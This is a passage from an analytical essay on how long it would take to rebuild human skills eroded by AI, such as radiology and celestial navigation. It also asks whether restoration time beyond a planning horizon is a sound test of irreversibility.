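The shortest studies found the largest effects, and the two that lasted a year or more found no significant loss. That could mean that people adapt, or that doctors keep a well-practised skill better than beginners acquire a new one. The studies differ too much in their subjects and methods to tell which.

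No study has shown AI causing a loss that lasts for decades, and none could have yet, because the Polish centres got their AI only in 2021 and the Turkish pupils got theirs in 2023. By comparison, Waldinger could follow German science departments for almost fifty years after the dismissals. Of the five studies in the table, only the Norwegian trial removed AI after months of routine use and then kept testing people at their ordinary work.

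## How long it would take to rebuild capacities eroded by AI

Nobody has yet followed people as they rebuilt a skill that AI had eroded. The nearest evidence comes from people who stopped practising for other reasons, such as a career break or a pandemic, and later returned. Most of them seem to have needed weeks or months. But they returned to professions in which other people had kept working and could teach them. Researchers who have modelled a society without such people expect rebuilding to take far longer.

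### Coming back after a break

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under a microscope and had then hardly practised for a year. Their median time for twelve stitches had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and they dropped the needle and thread more often, but they had kept about three quarters of the speed they gained on the course. After resting for about five minutes, they tried again and were as fast as they had been a year earlier. The quality of their stitching also improved, but did not fully return to its earlier level. Some of the loss may have occurred because the students had warmed up before the earlier test but not before this one.

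Experts usually keep more of a skill than novices do. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a comparison of surgeons trained in keyhole procedures. Experienced surgeons still had much of the skill 18 months later, while novices had fallen back to where they started within 6 to 18 months. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, includes an experiment in which people with more original training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. In another experiment, though, people who had practised for eight hours did no better after a two-year gap than people who had practised for one, so a little extra training may not help for long.

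Doctors who have been away from practice for years often need retraining. Main and Anderson report that when 62 American doctors applied to return, assessors judged that 24% needed little or no further education, 69% needed a structured programme and 6% needed to retrain as hospital residents. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse.

Green, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Success and Challenge When Returning to Clinical Practice*, describe a programme in Philadelphia that retrains anaesthetists in six-week blocks. Twelve people took it between 2012 and 2018, after breaks of up to ten years, and nine achieved the goal they had set themselves, usually a job or a residency place. That result doesn't measure how well they could anaesthetise a patient. Participants watched operations and practised in simulations, but did no hands-on work with patients. The anaesthesia department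 took only one returning doctor at a time. An earlier version of the programme had retrained more than 400 doctors before its hospital closed in 1993, and the college didn't restart it until 2006.

Patients may suffer while doctors get back into practice. British eye surgeons did little routine cataract surgery for nine months during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they resumed, they tore the membrane behind the lens more often than before, although their patients were no riskier. *Impact of cessation of regular cataract surgery during the COVID pandemic*, which reports this finding, suggests that the surgeons' skills had faded. *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training* cites research on pilots which found that nobody returns from more than a few months away at better than 80% proficiency. A structured refresher can probably make up much of that loss. In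 an American experiment in the 1970s, experienced pilots who had not flown for four months showed no significant loss of skill after a refresher.

### The US Navy goes back to the stars

An organisation can also drop a skill on purpose and later want it back. Sailors once found their position by celestial navigation, measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. By 1995, Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites could locate a ship far more accurately, and the US Navy began to give up celestial navigation.

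Accounts differ on when the US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), written for the US Naval Academy's press office, says the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching it in 2000 and the academy in 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) says the academy cut its full course in 1998 and the fleet ended all training in 2006. Both may be right if the academy kept some lessons after dropping the course. The fleet began training ships' navigators again in 2011, and the academy resumed classes in summer 2015, partly because officers had begun to worry about cyberattacks.

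The fleet therefore went about five years without training anyone in celestial navigation, and the Naval Academy went between nine and seventeen. Neither had to rediscover anything, because the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching the subject. One of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy, which had kept its sextants. The Coast Guard's academy had dropped the subject only from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

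Volunteers had more trouble preserving the skill. In the early 1980s, a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded a society for celestial navigators that grew to more than 500 members. It disbanded in 2002 because, he told the Los Angeles Times, "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

The Navy's recovery was also quick because its goal was modest. The old course was required in the second year. Its replacement in 2015 was three hours of theory within another navigation course, although nearly 600 students a year also got some practice on summer cruises. That may be enough for a backup that sailors hope never to use, but it wouldn't produce many people who could teach the next generation.

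### How fast a lost skill regrows in theory

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate what happens when hardly anyone is left who can do the work. They are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. In their model, H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

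growth of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they do themselves. They also learn faster when they already know something. The learning rate is α, and the small number ε represents the ability to relearn from almost nothing, for instance from books. The second part represents forgetting, at a rate β.

Park and colleagues conclude that recovery from near-zero capability would take far longer than institutions plan for. They write that a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover from delegating its work for ten years.

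Their own equation gives a way to check this. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. The time capability takes to grow from zero to a level H* is then

recovery time = ln[(H* + ε) / (ε(1 − H*))] / (α(1 + ε))

For ε = 0.01 and a target of half of full capability, this is about 4.6 divided by α. The table gives the result for several values of α, treating each as a yearly rate.

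| Learning rate α | Where it comes from | Years to half capability, ε = 0.01 | Years to half capability, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper's setting when it estimates forgetting | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | An illustration | 46 | 23 |
| 0.05 | The paper's baseline setting | 92 | 45 |
| 0.013 | The paper's estimate from school tests | 352 | 174 |

Park and colleagues give a much longer time, about 1/(αε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,000 time units, the figure they give for reaching half capability. But 1/(αε) is how long full recovery would take if capability kept growing at its very slow initial rate. In the equation, people learn faster as they regain skill, so reaching half capability actually takes 92 time units. Elsewhere in the paper they give 77.8, which matches the exact solution if society starts with 1% of its capability instead of none.

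The correction matters most when little ability to relearn is left. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, recovery takes ten times longer under the approximation, but in the exact solution with α = 0.1 it rises only from 46 years to 69.

The claim that recovery would take centuries depends almost entirely on the learning rate, α, which nobody has measured for rebuilding a lost skill. Park and colleagues arrived at 0.013 by finding the value that best fitted mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption in each country as a stand-in for delegation. In those years pupils were being taught mathematics as usual, and no country was recovering from a collapse. The paper also doesn't state the time unit for α. If α is per year, its 95% confidence interval gives a recovery time of 120 to 570 years. If it is per round of tests, which normally took place every three years,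 the central estimate is over a thousand years.

The same rate gives implausibly long recovery times for small losses. A profession that had lost a fifth of its skill would need about 120 years to recover from 79% to 95%, or 16 years with α = 0.1. Doctors who return to work after a break do not take that long. People relearn a skill much faster than beginners learn it, but the model uses one rate for both.

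For a near-total loss, though, the weaker claim about planning horizons may well be right. If each expert trains one successor every ten years, as in the earlier training-pipeline calculation, α is about 0.07 and reaching half of full capability takes 66 years. It would take less than 30 years only if α were above 0.15.

It is unclear whether ten years of delegation could cause a near-total loss of skill. At the forgetting rate the paper estimates for airline pilots, 0.2% a month, they would still have 79% of their skill after ten years. At the rate for colonoscopy, 2% a week, doctors would have almost none left, but this result extrapolates a disputed three-month drop to a decade.

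Park and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the model's predictions of sudden collapse and failed recovery, which they say remain hypotheses until longer studies test them. They also say the school scores can't establish what caused the decline.

### When giving up AI is not enough

In the model by Park and colleagues, people who give up AI always recover eventually. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a case in which they don't. The skill in question is adaptive capacity, z, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People maintain it by exploring, for example by diagnosing a fault themselves or testing several solutions. With the numbers Battu uses for illustration,

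growth of z = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

where s is the amount of exploring people do, from 0 to 1. Without AI, s is 0.85. With the heaviest use of AI that supplies ready answers, it falls to 0.25.

Battu assumes that an hour of exploring builds much more capacity when there are mentors and working routines to build on, so learning is roughly proportional to the square of capacity. If capacity falls to a tenth, learning falls to roughly a hundredth, while decay falls only to a tenth. In this model, a society at 50% capacity recovers to about 95% without AI, but a society at 2% keeps declining even after it gives up AI, because it forgets faster than it learns.

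Below a threshold of 4.6%, the model has true hysteresis, meaning that giving up AI is not enough for capacity to recover and society needs a direct effort, such as apprenticeships or retraining, to raise it above the threshold. Recovery from just above the threshold is possible but slow. Battu gives no time unit, but if capacity would halve in ten years when people stopped exploring altogether, climbing from 10% to 50% would take about 64 years, and from 5% to 50% about 270. On the same assumption, it would take more than 70 years of the heaviest AI use for capacity to fall below the threshold.

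These figures shouldn't guide policy. Battu says they illustrate the mechanism and "are not calibrated estimates". If people without AI explored at 0.60 instead of 0.85, the line would be at 21% rather than 4.6%. If learning didn't depend so strongly on existing capacity, there might be no line at all. The model also leaves out politics, competition between firms and differences between workers. AI that prompted people to explore more, for instance by offering rival explanations for them to test, would raise capacity.

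Battu proposes an experiment to test whether the effect exists. Researchers would bring teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, then retrain some of them. If teams that had once relied heavily on AI still did worse on unfamiliar problems, and retraining closed the gap, that would support the model. Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet.

### Rebuilding radiology

Radiology illustrates the difference between a small loss and a near-total one. A British radiologist trains for at least twelve years, with five in medical school, two as a junior doctor and at least five in radiology. Only the radiology training requires other radiologists as teachers.

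Suppose AI has made radiologists a fifth worse at reading scans without it, about the same drop as in the Polish colonoscopy study, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls a "contested first signal" of deskilling. They are all still working, so hospitals can have them read some scans unaided. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that people can, in principle, regain lost skills by going back to the practice that AI replaced. Judging by doctors who return from career breaks, this might take weeks or months. If 3,000 radiologists each needed a six-week course and only 100 could take it at a time, retraining them all would take about three and a half years.

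Suppose that AI has read nearly every scan for decades and only 5 radiologists remain for every 100 the country once had. If each trains one new radiologist every five years, the number doubles in that time, and the profession is back to full strength after 25 years.

| State of the profession | How it rebuilds | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at work, a fifth worse without AI | Reading some scans unaided | Weeks or months |
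| Everyone at work, all needing a course | 100 places, six weeks each | About 3.5 years |
| 5 in 100 left | Each trains three doctors at a time | 15 years |
| 5 in 100 left | Each trains one doctor at a time | 25 years |
| 5 in 100 left, no junior doctors available | Each trains one, starting with school-leavers | 32 years |

A small loss of radiologists can be repaired within an electoral cycle, but a near-total loss takes about a generation to repair, or longer if the last five radiologists are close to retirement. The calculation also assumes that new radiologists are as good as the old ones, which is probably optimistic given what happened in the German science departments.

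### What could speed rebuilding up

AI might help by teaching. A program could show trainees thousands of scans and explain each mistake, so one radiologist might supervise ten trainees instead of one. But the evidence so far is discouraging. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), AI that withholds answers can prevent people from losing skill, but studies have yet to show that people who use it end up more skilled than those who learn without AI. The people in those studies were mostly beginners learning something new. No one has tested whether AI could help experts regain skills they have lost, or replace teachers who no longer exist.

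Skills learned from a person may also last longer. In the stitching experiment, some students had learned from surgeons and others only from videos. The two groups were about equally fast at the end of the course, but a year later the video group had slowed down by a median of nine minutes and the surgeon-taught group by four. Schildt and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, since the groups had only 15 and 10 people. The result also may not apply to AI tutors, which can respond to a student in a way that a video can't.

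Good records would help radiology more than most professions. Hospitals keep old scans along with the biopsy results that later showed whether a patient had cancer, so a trainee could check every answer even if no radiologist were alive. Testing each batch similarly helped the American nuclear agency relearn how to make Fogbank. Records would help less with a skill like calming a frightened patient, where nobody has written down the right answer.

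Former experts are another resource. *A national survey of 'inactive' physicians in the United States of America* argues that retraining doctors who have left medicine is much quicker than training new ones, and probably much cheaper. But over 60% of the doctors still inactive or retired had been away for five years or more, and fewer than a quarter of the inactive doctors had firm plans to return.

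A country can also bring in teachers from abroad, as the Barrow shipyard did with American submarine builders. This works only if another country has kept the skill, which is usually the case after a war or a budget cut. But hospitals around the world can buy the same AI systems in the same few years, so they might all stop training radiologists at about the same time.

### Work that nobody wants to pay for

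Rebuilding can fail for lack of paid work, even when there are teachers and willing students. Trainees become experts by being paid to do the job for several years, slowly and with mistakes. If AI reads a scan in seconds for almost nothing, a hospital has little reason to pay a trainee to spend twenty minutes on it. The hospital would want trained radiologists if the AI failed, but it would prefer that another hospital train them.

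In Battu's model, whoever uses AI gets the whole benefit of faster work today, while the value of keeping people capable is spread across society and into the future. Firms therefore use more AI than would be best for everyone, even if each acts sensibly.

The Navy avoided this because it was both the employer and the customer. The chief of naval operations could require officers to learn celestial navigation, and no competitor could undercut the Navy by skipping the training. A national health service could do something similar for radiology. This would be much harder in a field such as programming, where thousands of firms compete and no single authority can set requirements for all of them.

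Paying for retraining once isn't enough either, because the new experts will lose the skill again if AI does all the work. Commercial pilots normally have to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep flying passengers, a minimum meant to prevent this kind of loss.

### The price of staying in practice

If rebuilding a skill is slow and hard to fund, keeping it may be cheaper. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that makes people do a fixed share of their work without AI, for a case where AI is nearly as capable as human experts.

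| Share of work done without AI | Capability that remains |
|---|---|
| No rule | 16% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 53% |

The paper recommends one day a week without AI. It estimates that people would produce about 20% less on that day, or about 4% less over the whole week. It says the rule "preserves 92% more capability", which means that people would keep 31% of their capability instead of 16%, and still lose more than two thirds. The introduction says that a 20% rule would preserve most human capability, but in the paper's simulation that requires a 40% rule. All of these numbers depend on the same unmeasured learning rate as before.

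The Swedish breast-screening trial can be used to estimate the effects of having radiologists read some scans without AI. AI cut reading work by 44% in the trial, so a job that once needed 100 radiologists would need 56. If they read a tenth of the scans without AI, the hospitals would need about 60, or 8% more. Some cancers would also be missed. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so for every 100,000 women screened, reading a tenth of the scans unaided would miss about 14 cancers that AI would have helped to find.

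Hospitals could avoid most of that harm by having radiologists decide first and showing them the AI's opinion afterwards. Battu suggests this for cases where mistakes are serious. Hospitals would lose the time AI saves on those scans, but would still find the extra cancers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests this might also protect skill. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people's performance after losing AI help depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. The experiment was short, though, and used a simulated assistant.

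If AI reads nearly everything alone, hospitals could instead keep a small group of radiologists who always work without it. They couldn't do everyone's work if the AI failed, but they could train new radiologists. If each trained one person at a time, a country would have to keep 25 of its original 100 radiologists to restore the profession within ten years. If each could train three at a time, 7 would be enough. The salaries of those 7 would be 7% of the old wage bill, and they would still be reading scans.

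A small group has another advantage, because giving everyone a little practice may leave nobody good enough. Officials of the US Army National Guard, a part-time reserve force, told auditors that its helicopter pilots need at least 6.77 hours of flying a month to maintain their skills, and most weren't getting it, according to AIN (2023), an aviation news service. The Guard wanted them to fly more than nine hours a month, but pilots of its main helicopter types averaged less than that in 2019 and 2020, and officials didn't expect to reach that goal before 2026.

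Money is a common reason for such shortfalls. In 2025, the head of the US Air Force Reserve told Congress that he was $26 million short of the cost of his pilots' planned flying, and that the money would probably run out by early September (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reserve Pilots Short $26 Million for Flying Hours*). Like any long programme, a practising minimum needs funding in every budget. Cancelling it saves money at once, and as long as the AI works, few patients would notice that their radiologists could no longer manage without it.

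## Whether outlasting a planning horizon is a sound test of irreversibility

If a health service let its radiologists' unaided skills die out, a later government could rebuild the profession, but the work might take decades. A minister deciding today needs a way to judge whether anyone would finish it. One quick way is the horizon test, which treats damage as practically irreversible if restoration would take longer than the planning horizon of the people who would have to do it.

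1. The damage will remain unless people keep working on the repair until it is complete.
2. The repair will take longer than those people's planning horizon.
3. People seldom keep paying for results that lie beyond their planning horizon.
4. Therefore nobody should expect them to complete the repair.

People may pay for a repair even when its results lie beyond their planning horizon, which weakens the third premise. Those results by definition have no influence on what they decide, but they can have other reasons to pay. A court-supervised schedule and more than ten thousand jobs have helped keep Congress funding the Hanford clean-up for decades. Ten successive governments can complete a forty-year repair if each has some reason to renew it, and all of those reasons can be short-term. A long restoration time therefore makes failure more likely, but not certain.

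### What the label changes

Calling damage irreversible affects how much evidence officials need before they act and how much they should spend to prevent it. The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any irreversible commitment of resources before they approve a project.

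Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, propose a stricter rule for damage to communities. They think governments should never adopt a policy they expect to cause irreversible social harm without a very strong justification, such as the community's informed consent.

Calling a harm irreversible is not enough to justify special caution. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, yet nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. He finds two better reasons for caution. Some things, such as a species, are unlike anything people could get in exchange, and when people expect to learn more later, it can be worth paying to keep their options open.

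The second reason goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If they preserve it now, they can still allow logging later, but clearing it can't be undone. So when they are unsure what the forest is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that this benefit exists only if the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting will bring new information.

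Suppose the health service is thinking of closing its training programme for radiologists. The example covers two periods of twenty years and ignores interest. Training costs £30 million in each period. At the start of the second period, the service will find out whether it still needs radiologists who can work without AI. There is a 50% chance that it will. If it needs them and has none, the harm to patients is valued at £100 million. The service has three choices.

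- Close the programme now, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = £50 million.
- Commit to training in both periods, at a cost of £60 million.
- Train now and decide later, at an expected cost of 30 + 0.5 × 30 = £45 million.

An official who compared only the first two choices would close the programme. Waiting is £5 million cheaper than closing, and this saving is the option value. If the service expected to learn nothing in the first twenty years, closing would be the cheapest choice.

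So far the example assumes that nobody could rebuild the profession. Now suppose a later government could do it at a total cost of £60 million, including the harm to patients in the meantime, and would do so with probability r. Then

expected cost of closing now = 0.5 × [60r + 100(1 − r)] = 50 − 20r

| Chance that a later government rebuilds | Expected cost of closing now | Most that training in the first period is worth | Best choice if it costs £30 million |
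|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £30 million | £15 million | Close |
| 50% | £40 million | £25 million | Close |
| 10% | £48 million | £33 million | Keep training |
| 0% | £50 million | £35 million | Keep training |

(The third column is the cost of closing minus £15 million, the expected cost of training in the second period.)

A loss that nobody will repair is worth £35 million to avoid, more than twice as much as one that somebody is certain to repair. The figure is the same whether the later government can't rebuild or won't. At a 10% chance of repair, the service should act almost as if repair were impossible. The decision changes when the chance falls below 25%, and the restoration time matters only if it affects that chance or the cost.

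Caution can also lead to irreversible losses. A doctor who trains for twelve years for a job that AI then takes over can't recover those years. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) makes the same point about investments in low-emission technology, which may prove useless if policy or science changes. Sunstein adds that later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may find repair easier than people expect today.

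The extra payment that option value justifies may also be small. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but made far less difference than properly valuing the forests' other benefits. In the training example, the £5 million is also small beside the £100 million at stake for patients, so misjudging the harm to patients could easily matter more.

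### Unable or merely unwilling

A critic might object that the horizon test doesn't distinguish what people can't do from what they choose not to do. If a government could retrain its surgeons over forty years but prefers to spend the money elsewhere, it seems odd to call the result of that choice irreversible.

Philosophers have struggled to define irreversibility. Every change is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way, but none is in the sense that people could undo its effects with enough time, energy and money. Pols and Romijn discuss this puzzle, citing Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001), and get around it by asking for whom a change is irreversible.

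*Irreversible Social Change* (2013) sets three conditions for calling a change irreversible. The effects must last for at least the lifetime of the person or group concerned, who must have no way of getting the means to undo them. The change must also destroy something that they have reason to think irreplaceable, or create something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste. These conditions build on work by the economist Aviel Verbruggen on duration, the cost of undoing a change, and the lack of a substitute.

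Pols and Romijn applied their ideas to a plantation in the Kisarawe district of Tanzania. A British company, Sun Biofuels, leased nearly 2,000 hectares there for 99 years to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub. The company destroyed a swamp that had supplied villagers with water in dry months, and they had to walk up to ten kilometres for it instead. Five years later the plantation went bankrupt, but the villagers couldn't go back to their old way of life. Anyone with earth-moving machinery could have dug out the swamp again, but the villagers had none, and Tanzanian law gave the state no way to return the land to them.

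It hardly mattered to those villagers whether the people with the machinery were unable or unwilling to help. The same is true of a patient who needs a surgeon, or a minister who will leave office long before a repair is complete. None of them controls what later governments do, so they should treat a likely refusal as a fact. A government can't reasonably treat its own refusal this way, and if it calls damage irreversible because it doesn't intend to repair it, it is using the word as an excuse.

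Sunstein discusses a 1989 case in which an American judge, Stephen Breyer, took this kind of reluctance into account. The government had failed to properly assess the environmental effects of a planned cargo port on an undeveloped island in Maine. Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly complete. A court might therefore have to stop the work early, even though officials would remain legally free to change their minds. Few governments would demolish a new port, even though it is physically possible.

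Pols and Romijn go further and say that policy-makers should evaluate a harmful law as permanent unless it has an expiry date, even if a later government might repeal it. This seems too strict. A law that the opposition has promised to repeal, and probably will after next year's election, does less expected harm than one that both parties support. An official who treats them alike ignores useful information about the chance of reversal.

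### Repair without far-sighted ministers

Governments can extend their planning horizons by creating funds, treaties and independent bodies that keep a programme going when ministers lose interest. Sunstein calls the benefit of such arrangements "precommitment value". Ulysses made a similar commitment when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

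This objection is correct about the second premise, but it helps only where such institutions exist or a government is about to create them. It also shows that preventing damage can conflict with repairing it, because option value is a reason to stay flexible before the damage, while a long repair usually requires a country's governments to give up some of that flexibility.

Institutions can prolong damage too. Tanzania's 99-year leases outlasted the companies that signed them. In 2012 the country introduced 33-year terms, which Pols and Romijn still consider very long and which exceed the generational horizon of 25 to 30 years.

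A related objection is that ministers aren't the only people who repair things. The US Navy recovered celestial navigation quickly because another academy had never stopped teaching it. Universities and medical colleges often plan further ahead than the government of the day, and a court can supervise a clean-up for decades. The horizon test should therefore use the planning horizon of whoever would do the repair.

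Long-lived institutions can also fail to repair damage. The German university departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind in 1980, 35 years after the war. Many universities also depend on public money, so a professor with a thirty-year plan may have funding for only three years.

Some damage heals without any policy, which makes the first premise false. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends partly on how far the effects would fade by themselves. Most of the ozone layer's recovery happens this way. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, apart from small exemptions. The costly part therefore took about 23 of the 79 years, and since then countries have mainly had to avoid starting again.

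Anyone using the horizon test could count only the years of sustained effort a repair needs. Repairing the ozone layer would then fall within the generational horizon, but rebuilding a profession with few teachers left would not, because someone would have to keep training new experts until the last year.

### Drawing a line in years

Any cut-off in years is somewhat arbitrary. With a thirty-year limit, a repair that takes 29 years counts as reversible and one that takes 31 as irreversible, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. Arbitrariness isn't a serious problem by itself. Countries set voting ages in much the same way, and Irish planners classify damage as permanent once it lasts sixty years.

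The test is troubling because its result can depend on which planning horizon is used. A repair that takes twenty years counts as irreversible if the horizon is an electoral term, but reversible if it is a generation. An official who chooses the horizon after seeing the repair estimate can get whichever result is convenient.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is only descriptive or also evaluative. The planning-horizon test is both, because how long a repair will take is a fact, even if nobody knows it, but whether that is too long depends on whose time matters. Officials could make the test fairer by choosing the horizon in advance and explaining their choice.

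Pols and Romijn avoid a single limit by scoring each harm from 1 to 3 for duration, for the cost of undoing it and for the lack of substitutes. The loss of the swamp scored 3 on all three. The plantation had also cut villagers off from their ancestors' graves, but that harm scored 2 for the cost of undoing it because charities and journalists helped them regain some access. These scores are more informative than one verdict, though Pols and Romijn admit that the scoring is partly subjective. They also had to set a time threshold, since a 3 for duration means longer than one generation.

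Judges have worked without a numerical threshold, which makes their standard less clear. In a 1987 case that Sunstein quotes, the US Supreme Court described environmental injury as "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". The Court thus put slow recovery in the same category as no recovery, without saying how slow it had to be. In the same decision, it refused to let lower courts presume that environmental harm is irreparable.

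Calling a loss irreversible may also discourage people from trying to repair it. Jacobs and Matthews found that many voters doubt whether distant benefits will ever arrive. If experts call a lost profession irreversible, those voters have one more reason to refuse to pay for rebuilding it, and the forecast may come true because people believed it. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it depends on when officials use the word, since a warning given before the damage is a reason to prevent it, while the same word used afterwards mostly discourages repair.

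The word "irreversible" therefore seems useful when people are deciding whether to allow the damage. Once it has happened, people deciding whether to repair it need to know how long each stage would take and what it would achieve. A profession that recovers half its members is still far more useful than one that recovers none. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even when people can do something about it, but not enough, though a partial recovery may well be enough for a patient who gets one of the available appointments.

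### Three tests on four cases

Two other tests might work better than comparing restoration time with a horizon. A probability test would measure how likely people are to complete the repair by some deadline, and a loss test would measure how much people will lose before then, which matters even if the repair succeeds. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, gives duties to future generations as one reason to avoid irreversible losses. A forty-year repair may satisfy a duty to people born in fifty years but fail those born next year.

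To compare the tests, suppose that damage counts as irreversible if

- its restoration time is longer than 30 years (horizon test);
- people have less than a 50% chance of completing the repair within 100 years (probability test);
- a typical person affected loses the equivalent of ten or more full years of what the damage took away (loss test). Twenty years of half the usual service would count as ten full years.

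The ozone layer fails the horizon test because its recovery takes 79 years, from 1987 to 2066. Recovery now looks likely, since most of the expensive work is done. If the yearly risk of a serious return to CFCs is 0.25%, which is only a guess, the chance of avoiding one from 2026 to 2066 is about 90%. Someone in 1987 who assumed a yearly risk of 1% would have put the chance of avoiding one for all 79 years at 45% and called the damage irreversible. The loss to a typical person is small. Even if the ozone over their home were 5% thinner for all 79 years, they would lose the equivalent of about four years of full protection.

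Suppose cleaning up the contaminated site takes sixty years of work. In each year of work, the government has a 2% chance of stopping for ten years, but finished work lasts. On average it stops 1.2 times. The clean-up misses the 100-year deadline only if the government stops at least five times, and the chance of that is below 1%. But if nobody can use the land until the clean-up is finished, the people who lived there lose it for at least sixty years, unless they get equally good land elsewhere.

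The earlier profession, with 10 of its 100 experts left, takes forty years to restore. If governments have a 5% chance each year of ending the restoration programme, it has a 13% chance of running for forty years without a break. If each cancelled programme immediately restarts from scratch, the chance of completing one within 100 years rises to about 49%. That assumes ten teachers are still available for every new attempt, which is unlikely, so the true figure is probably closer to 13%. Even if the first attempt succeeds, 90% of the experts are missing in the first decade, then 80%, 60% and 20% in the next three, so the public loses the equivalent of 25 years of the full profession's work.

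Public trust is the hardest case. It was still lower among people from heavily watched East German counties eighteen years after unification, but without a measurement from before the Stasi, nobody can tell how long recovery takes or how likely it is. Lichter and colleagues linked moderately heavier surveillance to an income gap of 84 euros a month. If that gap had stayed the same over those eighteen years, each person would have lost about €18,000, though some of that loss may have had nothing to do with trust.

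| Case | Horizon test | Probability test | Loss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Irreversible (79 years) | Reversible (about 90%) | Reversible (about 4 years) |
| Contaminated site | Irreversible (60 years) | Reversible (over 99%) | Irreversible (60 years or more), unless people get equivalent land |
| Profession with few teachers | Irreversible (40 years) | Probably irreversible (13% to 49%) | Irreversible (25 years) |
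| Public trust | No verdict (more than 18 years, end unknown) | No verdict | No verdict, though the lost income gives a rough idea of the harm |

The tests give the same answer only for the profession. If the question is whether people will complete the repair, the horizon test gives the wrong answer for ozone and probably for the site. It can also miss serious damage, because a ten-year school closure would count as reversible even for the children who lost most of their schooling.

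The rival tests also have weaknesses. The probability test needs a termination hazard, which nobody has measured for long repairs as a group. It also needs a deadline, since people may eventually repair almost anything, so it too depends on an arbitrary number of years. And it ignores what happens during the repair. The clean-up has a 99% chance of success, but many of the people who lost their land will die before it ends.

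The loss test accounts for that, but someone has to decide how to add up the losses. Four years of protection per person is less than sixty years without land, but it affects billions of people instead of a few thousand. Other losses can't be measured in years or euros, such as what it meant to the Kisarawe villagers to be shut out from their ancestors' graves, which they had visited often. Sunstein would still accept some trade-offs in such cases, because people make them all the time, but he wants people to notice that they are giving up something different in kind.

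Of the three tests, only the probability test directly measures practical irreversibility, which is a forecast about whether people will complete a repair. The horizon test is better as a first check because restoration time is usually easier to estimate than the chance of success. When that time exceeds the planning horizon, officials have good reason to ask who would keep the work going, and why. To decide how much to spend on prevention, they need to know both the chance of repair and the size of the loss, as in the training example. They have neither figure for public trust, and won't until researchers measure trust before the damage as well as after.
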